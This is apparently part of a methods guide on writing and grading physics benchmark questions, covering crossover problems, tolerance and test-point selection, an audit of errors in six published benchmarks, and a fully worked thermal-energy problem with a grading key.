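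The designer must also state the parameter range and whether it includes its endpoints. In one condensed-matter question, the range explicitly included the case in which electrons cannot hop between sites. According to *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol overlooked this case in all four attempts and accepted a claim that fails there.

A solver may follow habit even when the problem clearly states otherwise. Hu and colleagues examined a problem that specified an unusual form of an equation, yet three models used the textbook form. The models used the unusual form when background text repeated it beside the programming task. A modified condition such as the lid should therefore appear close to the request, where a solver is unlikely to miss it.

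### When an interpolation is a correct answer

Crossover problems have their own ambiguity. If the question is "find a simple expression for $\omega^2/gk$ that works for thin and thick layers", a physicist could reasonably answer $\tfrac13\tanh 3q$, which is simple and has both correct limits. Physicists often publish interpolations of this kind. A grader who rejects the answer is applying a requirement that isn't in the question. The words "estimate", "approximate" and "reasonable" cause the same difficulty.

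One remedy is to ask for the exact result within a named model, such as Debye's model of a crystal. If no closed form exists, the designer can specify an accuracy over a stated range, such as a relative error below 1% for every coupling from 0.01 to 100.

With the second remedy, the grader has to accept any formula that meets the standard, however the solver found it. Honda's interpolation that stays within 0.085% of the quartic integral is a correct answer to a question that asks for 1% accuracy, even if the designer hoped the solver would evaluate the integral. A designer who wants to test the derivation has to ask for it and have someone read it.

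The solver can tell from the word "exact" that an interpolation is not enough. But omitting it would change which answers are correct, so it satisfies the rule above. The word should also appear in the matched control.

### The Yale-led audit of six physics benchmarks

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* offers the most detailed evidence of how often published questions break these rules. A team led by Yale University examined text-only questions with definite final answers from six benchmarks. Three of these, UGPhysics, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, draw mainly on exercises and examinations. Experts wrote original questions for the other three: CritPt, CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter theory) and HLE-Physics (the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam).

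The reviewers attributed each case to one of three causes. A benchmark error is a defective question or reference answer, a grader error is a correct response that the grader rejected, and a model error is a wrong response to a sound question. A defective question always counted as a benchmark error, even if the model also reasoned badly.

| Benchmark | Questions tested | Questions reviewed | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
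|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 100 | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CritPt | 70 | 56 | 21 | unknown | 5 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 50 | 30 | unknown | 2 |
| Total | 622 | 356 | 194 | 95 | 19 |

The 308 cases are thus 63% benchmark errors, 31% grader errors and 6% model errors, but they come from two kinds of review. For the first four benchmarks, reviewers saw only the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed, after up to five attempts on HLE-Physics and PHYBench and one attempt on the other two. For CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, they reviewed every selected question, so a benchmark error there may not have lowered the model's score. They could not count grader errors for these two because they had no original verdicts on individual responses. Of the 95 known grader errors, 88 come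 from PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, whose graders follow fixed rules and sometimes reject a correct formula written in a different form.

The judgments were also not clear-cut. In the first four benchmarks, two reviewers independently classified 196 questions and disagreed on 56, which a third review settled. Another 54 questions had only one reviewer, as did every question in CritPt and CMT-Benchmark.

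The reviewers repaired defective questions in CritPt and CMT-Benchmark where they could, and removed defective questions from the other four benchmarks. The team then retested the models, using the same model-based grader for all of them. The table gives average accuracy over four attempts, except for the original CritPt scores, which are averaged over five.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.6-Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
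|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% | 47.0% → 75.7% | 41.0% → 64.9% |
| PHYBench | 87 | 26.5% → 90.2% | 39.5% → 87.6% | 46.5% → 89.9% |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 13.0% → 94.6% | 7.5% → 84.8% | 11.3% → 87.8% |
| UGPhysics | 82 | 83.0% → 92.1% | 78.3% → 87.8% | 86.5% → 90.9% |
| CritPt | 54 | 32.3% → 87.5% | 28.6% → 78.2% | 17.7% → 54.6% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 49 | 61.0% → 87.2% | 53.5% → 85.2% | 50.5% → 78.1% |

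These increases have different causes. On HLE-Physics, GPT-5.6-Sol first scored 47.3% on 202 questions, or about 96 correct answers. That would be 82% of the 116 questions kept, so removing questions it had failed could explain its whole increase. On PRISM-Physics, the same calculation raises its score only from 13% to 18%, so nearly all of the increase came from better grading.

CMT-Benchmark provides the best evidence that question wording and reference answers matter. GPT-5.6-Sol gained 26 points after the repairs, even though the team kept 49 of the 50 questions and used the same grader before and after. Repairs made less difference on CritPt. GPT-5.6-Sol already scored 82.6% on the 56 selected questions with the original wording, the reviewers' own reference answers, and the new grader.

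Still, the reviewers found defects in 21 of those 56 CritPt questions, despite the benchmark's long process of revision and expert review. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a separate review in which experts corrected 31 of CritPt's problem statements because they were incomplete, ambiguous or contained typos. Careful authors evidently overlook assumptions that seem obvious to them.

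One of the repaired CritPt questions is about the Kitaev honeycomb model, a lattice of quantum spins in which each spin interacts with three neighbours. The question set the three coupling strengths to 1 and asked for the number of ground states, the number of those in a certain class, and their energy to three decimal places. It did not say whether the couplings multiply Pauli matrices $\sigma$ or spin operators $S=\sigma/2$, and both conventions are common. Each interaction contains two such operators, so the choice changes the energy by a factor of four but does not affect the two counts. The reviewer repaired the question by writing out the energy operator with Pauli matrices.

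The same omission would cause a subtler error in a crossover problem. If the model also contained a magnetic field, the field term would have only one operator, so it would change by a factor of two between the conventions. The ratio of field to coupling, a natural control parameter, would then also change by a factor of two. A solver who chose the other convention would calculate a correct value at the wrong point of the crossover.

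### A checklist for the independent solver

Someone who did not write the problem should solve it before it is used, and a second person should too if possible. They should see only what the test-taker will see.

1. Solve the problem completely before looking at the reference answer or the list of limits.
2. Write down every assumption you had to add. The designer must either state it or show that it does not affect the answer.
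3. Try the other common convention for each symbol, such as cycles per second for angular frequency or diameter for radius. Check the effect at the requested point, not only in the limits.
4. Count the dimensionless numbers in the problem and confirm that the question fixes all but the control parameter.
5. Check that the question states the parameter range and whether it includes the ends.
6. Spend ten minutes building the best interpolation you can. If the wording permits it as an answer, the question needs "exact" or a stated accuracy.
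7. Confirm that you can reach the required precision with the tools the test-taker will have.
8. Delete each sentence in turn. If the correct answer stays the same, ask whether the sentence is a hint.
9. For multiple choice, try to pick the answer from the options alone. For a verdict, check that the correct derivations are correct and that each planted error changes the value at the requested point.
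10. Compare your result with the reference answer at every grading point. If they disagree, find the cause before anyone changes the question, then give the revised version to a new solver.

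## Grading by values inside the crossover

A grader that compares numbers needs a tolerance and a list of points, meaning the values of the control parameter at which it compares. The designer can calculate both from the reference answer $f$ and the screened wrong answers $w_1, w_2, \dots$

### Choosing the point and the tolerance

Writing the separation as a logarithm, $|\ln(w_j/f)|$, helps in this calculation. For small errors, it is almost the same as the relative difference. An answer 5% too high, for example, has a separation of 0.049. For large errors, the separation is the same whether an answer is too high or too low by a given factor. Answers of twice and half the correct value both have a separation of 0.693, but their relative differences are 100% and 50%.

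1. Lay out a grid of points, equally spaced in $\ln x$, from well below the crossover to well above it. Twenty points for every factor of ten are plenty for a smooth curve.
2. Compute $f$, every $w_j$ and every separation at each point.
3. At each point, record the smallest separation. It belongs to the wrong answer that is hardest to reject there.
4. Choose the point where this smallest separation is largest.

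In symbols, the chosen point is

$$x^*=\arg\max_x\,\min_j\left|\ln\frac{w_j(x)}{f(x)}\right|.$$

The reference answer to the modified water-wave problem is $1/(2+\coth q)$. The table gives the separations of four wrong answers at a few grid points.

| $q$ | $\tfrac13\tanh 3q$ | $\dfrac{q}{1+3q}$ | $\dfrac{q}{\sqrt{1+9q^2}}$ | $\dfrac{1}{\coth q+2\tanh q}$ | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
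| 0.1 | 0.156 | 0.077 | 0.142 | 0.162 | 0.077 |
| 0.2 | 0.235 | 0.124 | 0.192 | 0.258 | 0.124 |
| 0.4 | 0.252 | 0.172 | 0.171 | 0.312 | 0.171 |
| 1 | 0.094 | 0.188 | 0.047 | 0.155 | 0.047 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.142 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.033 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The best single point is $q\approx0.4$, where the two closest wrong answers are equally far from the correct value, one below it and one above. The question uses $q=1/3$, which is nearly as good, with a smallest separation of 0.160. Grading at $q=2$ with a 5% tolerance would accept three of the four wrong answers.

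The tolerance $\tau$ has a lower and an upper bound. As before, $\varepsilon$ is the numerical error of the stored reference value. Let $\eta$ be the accuracy that the question asks for, and $S$ the smallest separation at the chosen point. A response that meets the stated accuracy can differ from the stored value by as much as $\eta+\varepsilon$, and the closest wrong answer can come within $S-\varepsilon$ of it. The tolerance therefore has to satisfy

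$$\eta+\varepsilon\;\le\;\tau\;<\;S-\varepsilon.$$

The tolerance should be near its lower bound, because an unanticipated mistake may give a value closer to the correct one than any mistake on the list does. In the wave problem, $\varepsilon$ is negligible and the question asks for 1% accuracy, so a tolerance of 1% works and is one-seventeenth of the separation. A solver who rounds the correct value at $q=0.4$ to 0.216 passes. One who rounds it to 0.22 is 1.9% off and fails, which is fair only because the question states the accuracy. If the lower bound is more than about a third of $S$, looking for another quantity is safer than grading with so little margin.

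### When the reference answer passes through zero

Where $f$ is zero the logarithm has no value, and near that point a tiny error becomes a huge relative one. In van der Waals's model of a gas, the leading correction to the ideal gas law is proportional to

$$B=b\left(1-\frac{T_B}{T}\right),$$

where $b$ measures the size of the molecules and $T_B$ is the temperature at which attraction and repulsion cancel. At $T=1.01\,T_B$ the correct value is $0.0099\,b$. A solver whose $T_B$ is only 0.5% too high gets $0.0050\,b$, half the correct value.

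The simplest remedy is to choose points away from the zero. If the zero is interesting, the problem writer can ask for its position, since $T_B$ is a positive number that a grader can compare in the usual way. If a point near the zero is unavoidable, the grader can accept a response $r$ when $|r-f|\le\tau F$, where $F$ is a fixed scale such as $b$. With a 1% tolerance, the response $0.0050\,b$ then passes. The algorithm above still works if $|w_j-f|/F$ replaces the logarithm. $F$ has to be close to the typical size of $f$ in the crossover, because with a much larger $F$ the grader would accept every wrong answer.

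A response with the wrong sign also has no logarithm, so the grader should compare signs first.

### Why one point is not enough

A wrong curve can cross the correct one. In the wave problem, $q/\sqrt{1+9q^2}$ does so near $q=1.9$, and the averaged formula for the quartic integral does so near $g=0.41$. The algorithm keeps away from such crossings only for the wrong answers on its list. Consider one that is not on it, the power recipe with $n=-4/3$:

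$$\frac{q}{\left[1+(3q)^{4/3}\right]^{3/4}}.$$

A solver could get this formula by computing one accurate value and adjusting $n$ until the curve passes through it. The formula is 0.01% too high at $q=0.4$, so a grader using only that point would accept it at any sensible tolerance. It is 4.9% too high at $q=0.1$ and 5.5% too low at $q=1$, so a grader with a 1% tolerance would reject it at either point.

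Additional points work only if they are far enough apart, because the error of a smooth formula changes gradually. This one is still within 1% at $q=0.38$ and $q=0.42$. A reasonable rule is to keep the point from the algorithm and add one on each side, as far out as possible while both limiting forms are still wrong by several times the tolerance. For the wave problem, suitable points are $q=0.1$, where the thin-layer formula is 20% too high, and $q=1$, where the thick-layer formula is 10% too high.

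If a response must be right at every test point, failing at one point is enough to rule out a wrong answer. The designer can therefore choose the points as a set. For each wrong answer, what matters is its largest separation from the correct one at any point in the set, and the best set makes the smallest of these values as large as possible. If the formula with $n=-4/3$ is added to the four in the table, the best single point moves to $q\approx0.94$, where the smallest separation is only 0.054. Using $q=0.4$ and $q=1$ together raises this only to 0.057, but each of the four original formulas is then at least 0.171 from the correct one at one of the two points.

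Points deep in the limits don't help detect these errors, because a wrong answer with the correct leading behaviour has a ratio to $f$ that approaches 1 at both ends. In the table, no separation exceeds 0.020 at $q=0.01$ or 0.033 at $q=10$, so a grader with a 5% tolerance would accept all four formulas at both points. Such points catch solvers who get a limit wrong, but the matched control already identifies those solvers. If the grader awards partial credit for each correct value, these points also inflate a wrong answer's score. With two points in the crossover and three in the limits, a solver who merely interpolated would score 60%.

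### How existing graders compare values

Chung and colleagues adapted the grading method of programming contests for TPBench. Each problem asks for the final answer as a Python function with a given name and arguments. The grader extracts this function from the response and another from the expert's solution, runs both on the same inputs, and compares the outputs with a tolerance suited to rounding errors. The inputs cover different parameter ranges, including negative or complex values where these make sense. Each function may run for up to 30 seconds, and code that raises an error counts as wrong. Some problems pass the constants of nature to the function as arguments to avoid disputes about units.

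The example in their article happens to be a crossover problem. A photon of energy $E$ hits an electron of mass $m$ at rest and scatters through an angle $\theta$. Its new angular frequency is

$$\omega=\left[\frac{\hbar}{E}+\frac{\hbar(1-\cos\theta)}{mc^2}\right]^{-1},$$

which approaches $E/\hbar$ at low energy and $mc^2/\hbar(1-\cos\theta)$ at high energy. For $E=mc^2$ and a right angle, both limiting forms are twice the correct value, so inputs near there would expose a solver who used only one of them. But the exact answer is also the power recipe with $n=-1$. A solver who joined the limits through their reciprocals, without knowing why, would pass at every input. No grader of values can prevent this, so a designer should reject a quantity for which a simple interpolation is exact.

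Zhu and colleagues grade each type of CritPt answer differently. Physicists set a deliberately generous tolerance for each numerical answer, based on how sensitive the problem is. Exact results must agree to 12 significant digits by default. Algebra software compares symbolic expressions, with extra routines for those it can't simplify. For functions, experts choose test inputs that cover the physically meaningful range and its edges. If an answer has several parts, all must be correct. The grading server reports only the share of challenges solved, accepts only complete sets of 70 answers, and limits each account to ten submissions a day. These restrictions make it harder to work out a reference value by submitting slightly different answers.

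Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, built a grader to train small models on thousands of generated problems. It runs the reference code and the submitted code on the same inputs, usually five, and for almost every problem requires the outputs to agree within $10^{-6}$ at each input. Problems without parameters need only one comparison, and hard problems have up to ten. Code that fails or takes longer than 10 seconds counts as wrong. The researchers first picked inputs at random, but many were physically impossible and tested the robustness of the code instead of the physics. They then had an AI model choose inputs within the physical range.

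Woodward and colleagues argue that a wrong solution is very unlikely to match the reference to $10^{-6}$ across a whole sweep. The argument is convincing when the outputs are of order 1 and at least one input lies in the crossover. However, the $10^{-6}$ is an absolute difference, so its strictness depends on the size of the answer. For the radiation spectrum at $x=20$, the correct value is 0.0000165 and the wrong formula $x^2(1+x)e^{-x}$ is 5% too high. The difference is only 0.0000008, so the wrong formula passes at that input. A single atom's energy in joules is so small that even an answer of zero would pass, while an answer near one million would have to be correct to 12 digits. A relative tolerance avoids both problems.

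### Graders for approximate formulas

Two benchmarks from Harvard come closer to the subject of limits, because their answers are formulas that hold only when a parameter is small or large. *HARDMATH* (Fan, Martinson and colleagues, 2024) has 1,466 problems, generated by computer along with their solutions. To verify a solution, the software compares the formula with the exact numerical value at points in each regime where the formula should hold, and keeps the problem only if the formula is less than 10% off. The regimes depend on the type of problem. Polynomial roots have one formula for a small parameter and another for a large one. Nonlinear differential equations have one near the starting point and another near the point where the solution becomes infinite. One family of integrals has only a large-parameter formula. Another has three regimes, and the formula for the middle one is also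 a limiting form. None of the formulas covers the range between two regimes.

One of the article's sample solutions shows how a check at a badly chosen point could miss a mistake. The solution estimates the integral of $1/(\epsilon+2x^6+2x^9+5x^{11}+5x^{13})$ from 0 to 56 as the height of the curve times its width. For large $\epsilon$ the highest power dominates, so the estimate should be $(\epsilon/5)^{1/13}/\epsilon$. The printed formula is $0.7647/\epsilon^{0.8333}$, or $(\epsilon/5)^{1/6}/\epsilon$, which uses the exponent for the lowest power. A check at $\epsilon=5$ would miss this error because the two expressions are equal there, but at $\epsilon=10^6$ the printed formula gives about three times the correct estimate.

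For small $\epsilon$, the same solution gives $0.891\,\epsilon^{-5/6}$, but the exact leading coefficient is 0.933. A strict comparison against this approximate reference would mark the exact coefficient wrong because it is 4.7% higher. Fan and colleagues grade responses by comparing formulas symbolically and numerically. For roots, differential equations and integrals, they also have GPT-4o apply a marking scheme, partly because some of these problems allow a narrow range of correct answers.

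The successor, *HARDMath2* (Roggeveen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), contains 211 problems that students wrote during a graduate course. Each student submitted a notebook comparing the approximate solution with a full numerical one, and other students checked it. The grader gives every variable in the response and in the reference formula a random value between 1 and 2, then tests whether the two formulas produce nearly the same number. It does not use the numerical solutions from the notebooks.

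This procedure is a good test of whether two formulas are the same, but not of whether the response is accurate. One problem in the article asks for an approximate solution of $\epsilon y''-xy'+x^3y=0$ between $x=0$ and $x=1$, for small $\epsilon$, with $y(0)=A$ and $y(1)=B$. The reference answer is

$$y\approx Ae^{x^3/3}+\left(B-Ae^{1/3}\right)e^{-(1-x)/\epsilon}.$$

Replacing $(1-x)$ in the last exponent by $(1-x^2)/2$ gives an equally valid leading-order answer, because the last term matters only close to $x=1$, where the two expressions are almost equal. With $A=1$, $B=2$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the formulas never differ by more than about 0.1%. The grader might draw the point $x=\epsilon=1.5$, where they differ by 1.9%, but that point lies outside the interval in the question, and $\epsilon$ is not small there.

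Neither benchmark compares responses with accurate values inside a crossover. Both verify their reference solutions numerically, and a designer can adapt that check by moving its points into the crossover and applying it to the responses.

### Symbols, edit distance and language models as judges

A grader can also compare the formulas themselves, or leave the decision to a language model. Each method has its own characteristic errors.

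| Method | Can reject a correct answer when | Can accept a wrong answer when |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic equivalence | The software cannot simplify the difference to zero | It assumes that a variable is positive and the variable may be negative |
| Edit distance | Two equal formulas look different | A near-copy with one wrong number earns partial credit |
| Language model as judge | The response uses an unfamiliar form or convention | A wrong formula looks plausible and has the right limits |
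| Values at chosen points | The tolerance is too tight or the code fails | The wrong curve is close to the correct one at every point |

Checking symbolic equivalence rejects every wrong answer that shares the correct limits, however close it is to the correct one. But it needs a closed form, and it also rejects an interpolation that meets the accuracy the question asked for. In practice it misses many correct answers. Liu and colleagues first used algebra software on their 75 field theory problems and passed any response it couldn't confirm to Claude Opus 5. The software alone confirmed 68% of GPT-6.1-Sol's answers, and with the judge the score was 100%. The ranking changed too. Llama 4 Maverick scored higher than GPT-5.6-Terra with the software alone (64.0% against 61.3%) but lower once the judge was added (74.7% against 96.0%). If the judge was mostly right, the symbolic score depended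 heavily on how a model writes its formulas.

Edit distance is meant to be more forgiving. In *PHYBench*, Qiu, Guo and colleagues (2025) convert the response and the reference answer into trees whose nodes are numbers, variables and operations. They count the fewest node insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one tree into the other, with a discount for moving whole branches, and divide that count by the size of the reference tree. If the result is $r$, the score is 100 for $r=0$, $60-100r$ for $r$ between 0 and 0.6, and 0 above that. In their example, the correct tension in a string is $2mg+4mv_0^2/l$, and a response with 2 in place of the 4 scores 47. They estimate that this partial credit lets 500 problems distinguish models as well as about 1,500 problems marked right or wrong.

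The score depends on how a formula is written, which can have little to do with its value. One PHYBench problem places three identical balls on a smooth table, ties a rope around them and rests a fourth ball on top. It asks for the tension in the rope when each ball has weight $P$. The reference answer is $\sqrt6\,P/18$, and GPT-5.6-Sol answered $P/(3\sqrt6)$. Multiplying the top and bottom of the second by $\sqrt6$ gives the first, so both equal $0.1361P$. According to *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, PHYBench's scorer gave the response zero for both its partial score and its verdict. A comparison of values at $P=1$ would have accepted it.

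Comparing expression trees can also give partial credit to an answer with the wrong limit. The reference answer $1/(2+\coth q)$ has six nodes if the software keeps it in that form. The response $1/(3+\coth q)$ differs in one node and would score 43, although its thick-layer limit is 1/4 instead of 1/3. An interpolation within 0.1% of the correct curve at every $q$ would probably score zero.

A language model is attractive as a judge because it can recognise equal formulas in different forms, but its reliability depends on the model. On TPBench's 11 research-level problems, OpenAI's o3-mini made 55 attempts, of which eight (about 15%) passed the numerical check. GPT-4o read the attempts alongside the expert's solutions and gave 36 of the 55 an A, the grade for a solution with few or no errors. Chung and colleagues found that different judges disagreed considerably with each other and with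 people, and that models often could not tell whether two expressions were equal. GPT-4o was a mid-range model even in early 2025, so its error rate is weak evidence about current models.

GPT-5.6-Sol's CritPt score rose from 32.3% to 82.6% when the Yale-led team used its own reference answers and a language model as judge, before repairing any question. If the 14 challenges that the team did not review were all counted as failures, the second score would still correspond to 66% of the full set. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* attributes most of the gap to differences in evaluation. Overly strict grading code, errors in CritPt's own reference answers, a lenient judge and the tools that the team gave the model could all have contributed.

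A judge that does not calculate has difficulty catching a wrong answer that shares the correct limits, because the answer looks reasonable and passes the quick checks a reader would apply. For crossover problems, it is therefore better to use a model only to find the final answer in the response and rewrite it as code, and to do the comparison in code.

### How numerical grading fails

Most failures of numerical grading leave a recognisable pattern in the results.

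| Failure | Symptom |
|---|---|
| Tolerance too loose | A wrong answer from the designer's list passes |
| Tolerance too tight | Correct answers fail after rounding, or when the solver used another method |
| Different units | Response divided by reference gives the same number at every point |
| Extra factor in the control parameter | The ratio varies, but the response matches the reference at a shifted parameter |
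| Overflow or lost digits | Infinite, undefined or zero output at extreme inputs |
| Faulty reference answer | Independent solvers agree with each other and disagree with the reference |
| Correct value, wrong derivation | Nothing in the numbers |

The designer can check whether the tolerance is too loose or too tight before the test by running the grader on answers known to be right or wrong. The reference answer has to pass in several equivalent forms and when rounded to the requested accuracy, and every wrong answer on the list has to fail.

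Logging the ratio of response to reference helps distinguish unit errors from physical ones. A ratio of 6.28 at all three points suggests an extra factor of $2\pi$, and a ratio of 0.24 suggests a response in calories where the reference is in joules. If a solver of the wave problem takes $k$ to be 1 divided by the wavelength, the ratio is 0.19 at $q=0.1$, 0.26 at $q=0.4$ and 0.40 at $q=1$. No constant factor accounts for these ratios, but evaluating the reference answer at $q/2\pi$ reproduces the response exactly. The designer then has to decide whether the question defined $k$ clearly. The grader can also make unit errors. The audit cites work by Yosef and colleagues, who found errors in how symbolic graders handle units and number representation.

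Overflow is rare in the crossover, which is another reason to keep the test points there. At very small inputs, the usual problem is lost digits. Planck's formula contains $e^x-1$, and at $x=10^{-12}$ double-precision arithmetic gets this difference wrong by about 0.009%, so a correct formula typed in as a textbook prints it would fail a relative tolerance of $10^{-6}$. When a calculation divides infinity by infinity, Python's numerical libraries return NaN ("not a number"), and any test of whether NaN is larger or smaller than something comes out false. A grader that rejects a response if its error is above the tolerance will therefore accept NaN, but one that accepts a response only if its error is below the tolerance will correctly reject it.

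Some reference answers can be wrong even when most are valid. Woodward and colleagues found a problem whose reference code worked for only some of the test inputs, so correct submissions failed because they were more complete than the reference. They had kept only the generated problems that GPT-5 could solve, assuming that two models seldom make the same mistake. That assumption is riskier for crossover problems, where different models may make the same mistake by using a familiar formula, so a second numerical calculation is better protection.

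Grading by values alone cannot detect a wrong derivation that ends in a correct answer. Liu and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 check the reasoning behind correct final answers, and it classified 7.2% of these answers, on average across 39 models, as not following from the work shown. The rate was 20% to 40% for Llama models and close to zero for several of the strongest models. In one case, Llama 4 Maverick calculated a matrix entry as $28h^2+8h$, then wrote $8h^2+4h$ in the matrix without explanation and obtained the correct determinant. In another, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an expression that simplifies to a constant, mentioned "careful sign tracking (which many references confirm)", and then gave the correct formula, which depends on a parameter $\lambda$.

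Grading at several values of the control parameter helps catch mistakes that cancel, since two mistakes that happen to cancel at one value will rarely cancel at three. It does not help when a solver remembers the correct formula, because the answer is then right at every value, whatever the derivation. The only defences against this are a problem whose answer is not in the literature and a reader who checks the derivation.

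## A complete problem from derivation to grading key

This section's problem concerns the thermal energy of waves that move in a plane and have a minimum frequency, called the gap. The water-wave problem has a short closed-form answer, whereas the answer here has no elementary formula but is easy to compute. Three short wrong answers have the correct leading behaviour in both limits.

Such waves occur in layered magnets. *Fingerprinting Triangular-Lattice Antiferromagnet by Excitation Gaps* (Avers, Maksimov and colleagues, 2021) reports heat capacity measurements of CeCd₃As₃, whose magnetic atoms form flat triangular layers. In a magnetic field of 4.6 tesla, a spectrum of this kind fitted the low-temperature data with a gap equivalent to 0.16 K. At 0.2 K the gap is 0.8 times the thermal energy, so neither limiting formula applies.

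### From the spectrum to one integral

The waves obey $\omega^2=\Delta^2+c^2k^2$, where $\Delta$ is the gap and $c$ is the speed that short waves approach. Their quanta are bosons, so any number of them can share one wave. At temperature $T$, a wave of frequency $\omega$ has average thermal energy $\hbar\omega/(e^{\hbar\omega/k_BT}-1)$. The problem leaves out the zero-point energy $\hbar\omega/2$.

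A unit area has $k\,dk/2\pi$ waves with wavenumbers between $k$ and $k+dk$, so the thermal energy per area is

$$u=\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_0^\infty\frac{\hbar\omega}{e^{\hbar\omega/k_BT}-1}\,k\,dk.$$

Differentiating the spectrum gives $\omega\,d\omega=c^2k\,dk$, and $k=0$ corresponds to $\omega=\Delta$. With $x=\hbar\omega/k_BT$ and the control parameter $a=\hbar\Delta/k_BT$, this becomes

$$u=\frac{(k_BT)^3}{2\pi\hbar^2c^2}\,F(a),\qquad F(a)=\int_a^\infty\frac{x^2}{e^x-1}\,dx.$$

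The gap affects $F$ only through the lower limit of the integral. For a hot gas ($a\to0$), this limit is zero, and Weisstein's *Debye Functions* gives the integral as $2\zeta(3)=2.404$, where $\zeta(3)=1+1/2^3+1/3^3+\dots$. For a cold gas, $1/(e^x-1)$ is almost $e^{-x}$, and integrating by parts gives $(a^2+2a+2)e^{-a}$, whose leading term is $a^2e^{-a}$.

By the 5% criterion used for the earlier candidates, the crossover extends from $a\approx0.52$ to $a\approx39$. The upper end is so high because $a^2$ must be much larger than $2a$. A solver who keeps all three terms of the cold formula is already within 5% at $a=2$.

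### Computing F(1) by two routes

The first route starts from the hot end and subtracts the part of the integral between 0 and $a$. Weisstein's series for that part gives

$$F(a)=2\zeta(3)-\frac{a^2}{2}+\frac{a^3}{6}-\frac{a^4}{48}+\frac{a^6}{4320}-\dots,$$

which converges for $a<2\pi$. At $a=1$ the sum is $2.404114-0.5+0.166667-0.020833+0.000231-0.000004=2.050175$.

The second route starts from the cold end. Expanding $1/(e^x-1)$ as $e^{-x}+e^{-2x}+\dots$ and integrating each term gives

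$$F(a)=\sum_{n=1}^\infty e^{-na}\left(\frac{a^2}{n}+\frac{2a}{n^2}+\frac{2}{n^3}\right).$$

At $a=1$ the first term is 1.8394. The first two add up to 2.0086, the first five to 2.0493 and the first nine to 2.0502. With more terms, both routes give 2.0501746.

There are also exact values inside the crossover. The course notes *Bose−Einstein functions* define $g_n(z)=z+z^2/2^n+z^3/3^n+\dots$, and with $z=e^{-a}$ the sum above is $a^2g_1+2ag_2+2g_3$. Sachdev, in *Polylogarithm identities in a conformal field theory in three dimensions*, points out that $g_2$ and $g_3$ both reduce to simpler expressions at only three positive values of $z$. One is $z=1$, the hot limit. The other two give

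$$F(\ln2)=\tfrac74\zeta(3)+\tfrac13(\ln2)^3=2.2146,\qquad F(2\ln\varphi)=\tfrac85\zeta(3)+\tfrac16(2\ln\varphi)^3=2.0719,$$

where $\varphi=(1+\sqrt5)/2$ is the golden ratio and $2\ln\varphi\approx0.962$. The series reproduce both numbers.

Library functions provide another check, but their conventions differ. The GNU Scientific Library (GSL) includes a factor $2/x^2$ in its definition of the second Debye function $D_2$, and Weisstein does not. With GSL's definition, $F(a)=2\zeta(3)-\tfrac12a^2D_2(a)$. At $a=1$, someone who used GSL's value with Weisstein's definition would subtract 0.708 instead of 0.354.

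All of these calculations start from the same integral, so none of them would reveal a mistake in deriving it. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026), a benchmark of medical-physics calculations, had a similar problem. Two implementations of every solution agreed to about 15 digits on 60,000 items, but both followed one written specification, which misstated one rule of a radiation-shielding report and left another factor open. Nusrat found both problems only by reading the report after testing the models.

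For the present problem, a designer can check the change of variable by integrating the first expression for $u$ numerically over $k$, which again gives $F(1)=2.0502$. The designer can check the rest of the $a$-dependence against the formulas of Avers and colleagues. Differentiating $u$ with respect to temperature gives a heat capacity proportional to $T^2(3F-aF')$, which is proportional to $T^2[1-a^2/12\zeta(3)]$ for a hot gas and to $T^2(a^3+3a^2+6a+6)e^{-a}$ for a cold one. Both agree with the published limiting forms. Those forms do not specify the overall constant, so they do not test the factor $1/2\pi$.

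### Three wrong answers

Write $s$ for $2\zeta(3)\approx2.404$. The three wrong answers are

$$A=(a^2+s)e^{-a},\qquad B=(a^2+2a+s)e^{-a},\qquad C=(a^2+sa+s)e^{-a}.$$

A solver who knows only the two limits would guess $A$. This solver reasons that a gap suppresses thermal energy by a factor $e^{-a}$, multiplies the hot-gas constant by that factor, and adds the cold-gas term.

$B$ starts from a correct calculation. The solver replaces $1/(e^x-1)$ with $e^{-x}$, which is valid for a cold gas, and obtains $(a^2+2a+2)e^{-a}$. At $a=0$ this gives 2 instead of 2.404, so the solver changes the last constant to 2.404. The result now has the correct limit at $a=0$, but it still relies on the approximation that caused the discrepancy.

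A solver arrives at $C$ after noticing that $F$ has no term proportional to $a$ near the hot end. Since the expansion of $e^{-a}$ begins $1-a$, the solver adds $sa$ inside the bracket to cancel the linear term.

### Running the checks

| Check | $F$ | $A$ | $B$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Hot limit, 2.404 | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Cold leading term, $a^2e^{-a}$ | pass | pass | pass | pass |
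| Falls steadily as $a$ grows | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Linear term at hot end, 0 | pass | $-2.404a$, fail | $-0.404a$, fail | pass |
| Quadratic term at hot end, $-0.5a^2$ | pass | $+2.202a^2$, fail | $+0.202a^2$, fail | $-0.202a^2$, fail |
| Next cold term, $2ae^{-a}$ | pass | absent, fail | pass | $2.404ae^{-a}$, fail |
| Area under the curve, 6.494 | pass | 4.404, fail | 6.404, fail | 6.808, fail |
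| Exact value at $a=\ln2$, 2.2146 | pass | 1.4423, fail | 2.1354, fail | 2.2755, fail |

All three wrong answers have the correct leading behaviour at both ends. At the hot end, expanding by one more power of $a$ rules out $A$ and $B$ but not $C$, because the coefficient of that term is zero in both $C$ and the correct answer. A solver who continues to the $a^2$ term can also rule out $C$. At the cold end, the next term rules out $A$ and $C$ but not $B$.

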